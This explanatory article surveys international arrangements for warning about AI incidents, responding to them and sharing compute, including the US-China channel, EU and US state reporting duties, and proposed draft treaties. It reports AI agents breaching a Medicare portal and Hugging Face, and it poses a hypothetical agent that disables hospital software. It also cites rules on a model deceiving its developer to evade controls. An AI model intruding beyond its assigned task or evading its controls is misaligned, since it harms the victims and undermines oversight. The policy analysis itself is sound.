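# Pre-negotiated international arrangements for AI incidents and compute sharing

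## What is a pre-negotiated arrangement, and why make one before an AI emergency?

Pre-negotiated international arrangements for AI incidents are agreements, or texts ready to become agreements, in which states and AI developers settle in advance how they will warn each other of a serious AI incident, help each other respond, and lend each other computing power. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes serious harm or a credible risk of it. Governments have long had such arrangements for nuclear accidents, epidemics, oil shortages and financial panics, but they have barely started making them for AI. The United States and China, for instance, agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*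 (2026).

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A uses an AI agent to collect figures on hospital waiting times. An agent is a system that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. One night it finds a flaw in the booking software of a hospital network in country B, uses it to get at more data, and knocks the booking system offline. Hospital staff do not know that an AI system caused the outage, let alone whose it is. The next morning, an engineer at the company notices odd entries in the agent's logs, but she cannot tell whether it did any damage and does not know whom to call in country B. Once officials there suspect an AI system, they must decide whether to call the company, the government of country A or their own cyber agency. Even if they all reach each other, they still have to settle how much the company must disclose, when its lawyers are advising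 silence, and who has the staff and computers to check whether the agent left anything behind.

Something similar happened in Australia in 2026, with less damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence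 of access to patient records.

Part of that delay was technical, since OpenAI found the breach only by going back over billions of agent runs. But the email also came 29 days after the internal record. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. An agreed deadline and contact could have shortened the waits both before and after the email.

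### Three forms

Pre-negotiated arrangements differ in how much work remains when an emergency arrives. The lightest form is the off-the-shelf agreement, a text that negotiators draft in advance and keep ready until a crisis or a shift in opinion makes it politically possible. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, proposes drafting such texts for AI. Its precedent is an American-led draft on phasing down HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

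The next kind is an agreement already in force whose duties apply only when a defined emergency occurs. The International Health Regulations, for example, require governments to report signs of a possible international health emergency within a fixed time. An agreement's trigger is the condition for using it, which may be a measured threshold or a decision by named people. Activation is the formal act of putting the agreement to use, and dormancy is the period when it exists but is not in use.

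The third form is a facility staffed around the clock, such as the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Agreements in force and staffed facilities count as standing arrangements, but a draft does not because it does not yet bind anyone.

Arrangements that are quicker to use cost more to maintain. A draft costs little to keep, but governments must still adopt it during the crisis. An agreement in force needs only activation, provided that someone remembers how to activate it. A staffed facility can respond immediately, but its members must pay for it even in years without an emergency. Many real arrangements combine these forms. The health regulations, for example, are a treaty with dormant duties, and the permanent staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) administer them.

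"Emergency" is a narrower term than "incident". Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* suggests reserving "emergency" for extraordinary events that risk severe harm across borders and exceed any single country's capacity to respond. Its definition would include events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, which matters for the hospital in country B because its staff would start with only a suspicion.

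### Warning, assistance and compute

A party to one of these arrangements can promise three different things. The first is notification, a warning that an incident has occurred or may affect others. In the hospital case, the company would tell country B's officials that its agent had been in the booking system. The second is assistance, which is help given afterwards, such as experts, forensic data or software fixes. Here the company would hand over the agent's logs and send engineers who know how the agent behaves.

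Compute is the processing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, on which developers train and run AI systems. Lending it is a kind of assistance, but it needs separate terms because chips are scarce and their owners are already using them for other work. The closest financial parallel is the swap line, in which one central bank lends its currency to another and holds the borrower's currency as security. The amount of compute needed can be large. Information Age reports that OpenAI, in its own clean-up, was using around 7,000 dedicated chips at more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its agents. Few hospital networks could do that with their own resources, and a small state would struggle too.

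Lawmakers have so far concentrated on warning. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, but "reporting is not response", as The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, puts it. The United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Chinese authorities, who are extending their general emergency framework to advanced AI, also treat warning and response as separate phases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A government with a right to early warning may still lack the people and tools to respond.

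### Why developers have to be parties

Treaties are normally made between states, but an arrangement for AI incidents that bound only states would leave out the organisations that hold most of what responders need.

The victim of an AI incident may not be able to tell who is responsible. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools, and could tell that an autonomous system was running it. According to Scientific American, it could not tell which model was behind the intrusion until OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. In the Medicare case the victim did not know about the attack at all. At the inquiry, Kwon accepted a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

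Developers also control the evidence. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and supplied two of the three researchers, has since said that investigators in the worst cases should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without terms agreed beforehand, each company decides after each incident how much evidence to give investigators.

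Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private corporations, rather than states, increasingly control access to the most advanced computing power, and that regulators mostly lack the hardware to evaluate a leading model independently. China, with its state-directed laboratories, is a partial exception. Other governments that promise to lend compute are mostly promising capacity they don't own.

States are still necessary because a developer cannot compel a rival to open its logs, admit foreign experts to a country or declare a public emergency. A company's internal commitments also do little to bind other companies. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, treats them as failures of coordination among the responsible organisations, and distinguishes one organisation's own framework from a standard shared by all the organisations an incident affects. In *When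 should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that nobody can tell whether a triggering condition has been met unless it is clear which data are available to whom at each stage of an incident.

### The case for agreeing early

The obvious reason to make an arrangement before an emergency is to save time. Officials in an emergency have to decide who may declare it, who speaks to the public and who keeps lines open between governments. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian relief worker, describes these questions as more institutional than technical. They take time to settle, and none depends much on the details of the incident, so there is little to gain by waiting. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* adds that many plausible incidents involve models, infrastructure and companies in another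 country, which brings foreign officials into decisions that are already slow at home. Having to contact many organisations for the first time at once adds to the delay. By late 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

Agreeing on terms in advance also saves time in a crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which lets different parties interpret a report the same way. AI developers' safety policies include no such shared standard. Each policy sets out what one company will do when a model crosses some threshold, and other companies have to guess at the reasoning. Countries don't seem to need close political ties to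 coordinate better than this. *The Crowd in the Machine* cites Israeli and Jordanian responders who rehearsed a joint response to a simulated earthquake and developed a common operating procedure for it. However, someone is usually responsible for an AI incident, which is not true of an earthquake.

The other reason to agree early is that before an incident nobody knows whose hospitals will fail, so each party has to judge a promise of help as both a possible giver and a possible receiver. Afterwards, the party in trouble will accept almost any terms, while the party with spare engineers or chips has a reason to demand something in return or to refuse.

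A mutual promise of help benefits both countries only if their chances of needing it are similar enough. Suppose the receiver gains *b* from help and the giver loses *c*, with *b* larger than *c*. Country A will need help with probability *p* and country B with probability *q*, and never both at once. The promise is then worth *pb* − *qc* on average to A, and *qb* − *pc* to B. Both countries gain if *p*/*q* lies between *c*/*b* and *b*/*c*. For example, if the receiver gains five times what the giver loses, both countries gain by signing unless one is at least five times as likely as the other to need help. Once an incident has happened, the giver no longer has this expected gain to consider, only the loss *c* from helping.

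By this reasoning, a warning should be easier to promise than compute. Sending a warning takes little effort and may prevent a great deal of harm, so even very unequal parties gain from promising to warn each other. (A warning can also embarrass the sender or expose it to legal claims, which may be why companies delay.) Taking chips away from paying work costs their owner far more, so the parties must be more equal for both to gain from promising compute. In AI, they are very unequal. A country without developers or big data centres can expect to ask for help more often than it gives any, and its partners know this. It would probably have to offer something else, perhaps money or access to evidence about incidents on its territory.

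Uncertainty about how much effort is enough to avert a disaster makes agreement harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players decide how much to invest in averting a shared catastrophe that strikes past some threshold. When the players did not know where the threshold lay, or how bad the consequences would be, investment collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Uncertainty about who will be hit should still make agreement easier, though that claim rests on reasoning rather than experiment. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty at once.

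Negotiators are also under less pressure before an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues note that governments can draft a text while putting off the disputes over enforcement, burden-sharing and limits to sovereignty. But those disputes are the most likely to prevent help, and they will return during the emergency if nobody goes back to them first.

### The case against

Planners may prepare for the wrong emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) built detailed scenarios to test the American government's readiness. They concede that no scenario will match reality perfectly, and ask only that scenarios be plausible. The risk of preparing for the wrong emergency is greater for AI than for reactors or viruses, because the harms from AI have no settled boundaries. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that compromises a laboratory's biosafety procedures.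 A plan that sorted incidents into cyber and biological categories could send that case to the wrong people.

This objection applies least to the routine parts of an arrangement. A plan for responding to stolen model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) is of little use when an AI agent gets into a hospital's computer systems. A list of contacts, a duty to preserve logs and a rule on who may call a meeting would help in either case.

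False confidence in a prepared arrangement is harder to guard against. When COVID-19 appeared, the International Health Regulations were in force, and WHO convened its emergency committee and declared an international emergency in January 2020. Governments still acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that no adequate international mechanism functioned effectively during the pandemic, partly because WHO lacked enforcement powers and partly because it had already been weakened. They acknowledge that the use of the prepared draft they propose would also depend on political will at the time.

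Improvisation does sometimes work. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment, disrupted British hospitals and forced some to divert ambulances. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, largely through informal contacts, and by evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Wilkinson and colleagues think the informality may have sped up the response. But the remedy was unusually simple, and Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw two months earlier.

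The Medicare breach is a smaller and more awkward example. Services Australia did have an inbox for security warnings and a cyber operations centre that works around the clock. OpenAI's warning went to the inbox, which staff checked once a day.

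## What have governments and AI developers agreed so far?

By late November 2026, governments and AI developers had made several agreements about reporting AI incidents but almost none about helping each other respond. The best known is the planned incident channel between the United States and China. Developers must also report some incidents to regulators in the European Union and California, and soon in New York. Governments cooperate on some technical work, and large American developers have a private agreement to share information about threats. Even if all these arrangements had been working in June 2026, they would not have given Services Australia a right to a prompt warning from OpenAI about the Medicare breach.

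### The channel between Washington and Beijing

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), covered only a dialogue and did not mention incidents.

On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed the incident channel, a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should be more open with each other, as countries are about other cross-border activity.

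Bessent and He, who already led their countries' trade talks, put the AI dialogue under the same mechanism. China's commerce ministry said they held a first session during the talks of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, though some news reports described the session planned for November as the first. This arrangement gives the dialogue two senior officials who speak to each other often. It also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

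The two governments announced the channel at the end of the summit, in one sentence each. The White House said in a fact sheet of 25 September that they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's sentence, published on 26 September, is almost the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI" (both texts are in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments also promised another exchange of views, "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the State Council's.

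The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both terms presumably cover the same systems for now, but the difference could matter in a dispute if one government argued that an ordinary AI agent was not "super intelligence", however much damage it had done.

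The channel has no enforcement or verification, and it doesn't restrain either country's AI development. War on the Rocks therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to lower the risk of misreading each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows, according to the US broadcaster VOA.

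At the same summit, China and the US agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, and neither government has explained which channel it would use for an incident involving a military AI system.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent discussed the dialogue again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

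EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that, according to Bessent, either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. That makes the country whose developer is responsible also responsible for the warning, which makes sense because the developer often knows first. But in the hospital case, country B had the outage and needed to ask whether a foreign agent had caused it. Bessent has not made clear publicly whether a government may use the channel to ask a question, or whether the other must answer.

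He has also suggested that later talks could produce protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such protocols might go further than warning, but for now they are only a possible topic for talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces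 Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA reviewed the results.

The most specific outcome comes from Bessent alone. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xi's published remarks on human control are much more general. Without a joint text, it is hard to know whether the two governments believe they have made the same promise.

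It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen and sat beside Trump at the start of the leaders' talks. Press accounts describe those talks but don't mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, or a contact point or starting date for the channel. The Chinese commerce ministry's deadline was the end of November. The next obvious occasion after that is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

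The two countries moved further apart on compute that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. The Treasury, which also leads the AI dialogue for the United States, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A warning channel can still operate under the rule because sending a warning doesn't require advanced chips, but any promise to lend such chips to a Chinese responder would probably need an exception.

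### What the two governments have left open

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, this was still not publicly known.

The investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an "incident" might be a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. The specialists VOA interviewed expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two countries to focus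 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

These thresholds would lead to opposite results in a case like the Medicare breach. If an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese government data portal in the same way, Triolo's threshold would require a warning as soon as the developer or its government found out. Because the agent had shut nothing down and the developer had found no sign of access to patient records, Chan's threshold probably would not require a warning, even though the Chinese agency would surely want one.

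Uncertainty about intent makes this harder. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell which it is facing. In an article that The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an agent's access to sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A channel could carry such an assurance quickly, but an attacker would send the same message. The recipient would need evidence to check it against, most obviously the developer's logs, and neither government has promised to hand over any.

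Public statements also name no office at either end of the channel, as EconoTimes observes, and they don't explain what should happen after an alert. No deadline for acknowledging an alert has been published. Triolo believes the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly. The people on duty would therefore have to understand an agent's logs and be able to reach a president at any hour.

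Neither government's sentence mentions companies. Triolo argues that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could the two agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also warns that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, and giving a useful warning about an American model may require revealing some of what the model can do.

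Even a complete channel between the United States and China would cover only those two countries. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian agency, as happened in June, the United States would have no obligations to Australia under its agreement with China.

### Reporting duties at home

The domestic systems that Triolo has in mind partly exist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares how far Chinese, European and American rules prepare for catastrophic AI risks.

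The broadest duty to report incidents is in the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as carrying systemic risk, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. They also point to the Code's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing,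 which removes one reason for delay.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so reporting duties come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with the legislature, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act. According to Zhang and colleagues, only Congress can generally override such state laws, despite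 a December 2025 executive order.

A short deadline is of little use if the law defines incidents narrowly. In California a critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone gets at or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

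The Medicare breach does not clearly fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, and the agent targeted an Australian portal rather than OpenAI's own controls. A Californian company could probably have kept a similar breach secret without breaking this law.

Deadlines also start only when the developer knows about an incident. In the Medicare case, a rule of 72 hours from discovery would have cut the 29 days OpenAI waited before sending its email to three. It would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and the company's internal record of it, which depended on how closely OpenAI was monitoring its own agents.

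China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a subject for mass monitoring. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines are not legally binding, but separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, whether or not AI was involved.

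Zhang and colleagues judge that China's measures still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophic risk remain underdeveloped. A warning channel would therefore have to connect two different definitions of an incident. China uses ten categories drawn from a general cybersecurity standard, while California lists four situations, most of which require that someone has already come to harm. An agent that quietly copies data from a foreign ministry would probably count as a security incident in China, but might not count in California.

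### Can a regulator warn another country?

None of these duties was designed to inform a foreign government, and the rules on passing reports abroad vary. The AI Act makes regulators keep what they receive confidential, but it lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if the two sides already have an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. That arrangement would need to be negotiated before an incident, because there would hardly be time during one.

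California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. When sharing reports, they must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. New York faces the same practical limit because the American constitution makes the federal government responsible for foreign relations.

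A warning about an AI incident could stop at any step between an American company and the people affected in China without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose an AI agent from a Californian company disables a Chinese port's scheduling software, and nobody is injured. The company may decide that this is not a critical safety incident under California law and report nothing. If it does report, it has 15 days to do so. Officials in Sacramento may then send the report to Washington, but they don't have to. In Washington, the report must reach the Treasury, which leads the dialogue with China, and someone there must decide whether an incident without casualties is serious enough to mention. Only then would He Lifeng's office hear of it, and Chinese officials would still have to find the port's engineers.

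The company could skip all this by calling the port, if it knew whom to call, and it might also call the White House. Either call would be voluntary, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia was.

### Institutes and international organisations

AI safety and security institutes, which test advanced models for their governments, are the government bodies best able to judge a technical warning. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The members have run joint tests of models and compared methods, and in late 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have not promised to warn each other or to provide experts in an emergency, and China is not a member.

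Even so, the network includes people in many countries who can interpret a model evaluation and already know one another. Without them, a new incident channel would have to build up that expertise and those relationships itself. Triolo suggests staffing the US-China channel from existing safety institutions, which would draw on the same kind of people. On the American side, this would mean working across departments, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the network's American member, is part of the Commerce Department, while Bessent runs the Treasury.

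The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and a common reporting framework in 2025. The framework has 29 criteria, covering such matters as the harm done, the system involved and the people affected. If regulators adopted it, those in Tokyo could understand a report written in Brussels without much rewriting, but the framework does not require anyone to send reports. The OECD also runs a public monitor, which collects incidents from news reports and so finds only those that journalists have already covered.

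The United Nations has the widest membership but is the least involved in handling incidents. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, limited to non-military uses of AI, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is meant to let governments and others discuss cooperation and share experience. It has no emergency staff and imposes no duty to notify anyone. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the talks with Washington and called for the UN to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak.

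### What developers have promised each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that large AI developers set up in 2023 to work on safety. In March 2025 it announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as a way of getting round a model's safeguards that might also work on a rival's model. The second is threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The third is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. This is a real step for competing companies, because a developer that finds its model helping with a dangerous task can alert the others before their models do the same.

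However, the information stays mostly among developers. The Forum did not announce any duty to warn an outside victim, to let investigators see a member's logs, or to lend engineers or chips. After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could have used the agreement to tell Google what its agents had done, but Hugging Face and Services Australia were not members. No Chinese developer was a member either, so the agreement does not help the US and China share information.

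Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the signatories promised to test models throughout their life cycle and address vulnerabilities promptly. The commitments cover each company's own models and don't include warning companies abroad.

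The newest promise by American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor might well find an incident that the company had missed or kept quiet, which would shorten the long delay before discovery. But the reported terms concern how each company supervises itself, and they include no duty to notify a victim or a foreign government and no offer of help.

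### The instruments compared

"Warning" in the table covers any promise or duty to report an incident, even if the report goes only to the developer's own regulator.

| Instrument | Parties | Legal force | Warning | Assistance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | United States, China | Political commitment; details unpublished | Yes, to the other government; threshold undefined | No | No |
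| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Act binding; Code voluntary | Yes, to the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Binding | Yes, to state authorities; 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Binding from January 2027 | Yes, to the state; 72 hours | No | No |
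| Chinese emergency response guidelines | Generative AI services in China | Guidance; separate cybersecurity rules are binding | Domestic only | Domestic only | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Voluntary | No | Joint testing, but no emergency help | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Open to any government or organisation | Voluntary | A common format, but no duty to report | No | No |
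| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Forum for discussion | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American developers at signing | Private agreement | Yes, among members | No | No |
| White House accord | US president and six American companies | Voluntary and unenforceable | No duty in its reported terms | No | No |

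## What standing arrangements for AI incidents have been proposed?

Most proposals for new arrangements aim to prevent AI incidents or improve warnings about them. A few mention help, but they rarely specify who would have to provide it or how much.

### A draft kept ready for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues explain in some detail how an off-the-shelf agreement might work. They think rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis, when governments stand to lose more by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating.

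Governments would first agree on the core scope and function of the agreement. In a "zero draft", an early text for discussion, they would settle the main obligations, the wording, how to carry the obligations out and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. Diplomats could also meet informally, as they did before the Kigali Amendment, to try out ideas without committing their governments. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the UN Global Dialogue as a possible venue.

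Negotiators would supplement this core with separate modules for different sectors, actors, institutions and kinds of harm. When a crisis came, governments would choose the modules that fitted it. After the hospital outage in country B, for example, they might adopt modules on health services and access to developers' logs, and leave one on financial markets for later. An amendment procedure would let them adjust the text afterwards.

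Governments would use existing bodies to monitor and enforce the agreement where they could, because new ones take time to build. They would also agree on the text, formally approve it and bring it into force in separate steps, so a government could support the draft early without paying for anything yet.

International organisations could move sooner by writing emergency protocols within their existing mandates. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks involving AI. The UN's office for digital technology could do the same for cross-border AI incidents.

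Wilkinson and colleagues propose teams of technical experts from allied countries, who would diagnose the threat and help contain it. The international network of AI institutes would host the teams, with governments that already share intelligence joining first. They also suggest regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities for states with less technical capacity. They don't say who would have to send a team, how soon, or who would pay. Starting with allies would make it easier to share sensitive evidence, but it would leave out China, where many of the most capable models are developed.

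The plan also depends on the right kind of crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their study of past emergencies that lasting agreements are most likely when the harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers equally, in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Agreement is less likely when the origins are disputed and there is an obvious party to blame, as would be true of many AI incidents. In the hospital case, country B bears the damage and a company in country A is responsible, so country A's government would have reason to resist a strict text just when country B wanted one.

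### What happened at Kigali

The precedent for this plan is the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced refrigerants that harmed the ozone layer, and they do very little damage to it. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the amendment is mainly a climate measure, although Wilkinson and colleagues present it as protecting the ozone layer.

Governments took seven years from the first drafts to adopt a phase-down of HFCs. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed it in 2009 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own draft later that year and kept submitting revised versions. China, India and several Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on HFCs in 2013, India submitted its own draft in 2015, and governments adopted the amendment in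 October 2016. It entered into force in January 2019. The United States, the leading sponsor of the North American draft, ratified the amendment only in 2022, 13 years after the first drafts.

Negotiators argued over the HFC text repeatedly and changed it a good deal, and no sudden disaster prompted them to take it up. Under the final version, most rich countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 2024, and India and a small group of other hot countries have until 2028 to do so. Much of the delay was over how to share the burden, one of the questions that Wilkinson and colleagues would leave until after a crisis.

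The Kigali Amendment better supports their advice to use existing institutions. It could rely on the Montreal Protocol, which already had universal membership, regular reporting, a procedure for countries that missed their targets, and a fund that helped developing countries pay for new equipment. An AI treaty would have no comparable institutions to rely on.

Negotiators also have more time to address a slow environmental problem than they would an AI incident. Each year of delay on HFCs added some warming, but an agreement in the seventh year was still worth having. An AI agent spreading through hospital networks may do most of its damage in days. Kigali is therefore a reasonable precedent for rules that governments adopt after an AI crisis, but a poor one for getting help during it. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions, which governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, are a closer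 precedent for a draft that a disaster makes urgent.

### Duties that begin before an incident

Other researchers would rather not wait for a crisis. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings, held since 2023, between leading scientists from China, the United States and other countries. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", under which each country's AI safety authority would take on a set of duties:

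- registering advanced models and requiring developers to disclose information about them;
- reporting incidents;
- setting tripwires, which are warning signs that require someone to act;
- preparing contingency plans.

An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. Members could enforce the measures by, for example, refusing market access to those that did not comply. The national authorities would also write a joint contingency plan for severe incidents.

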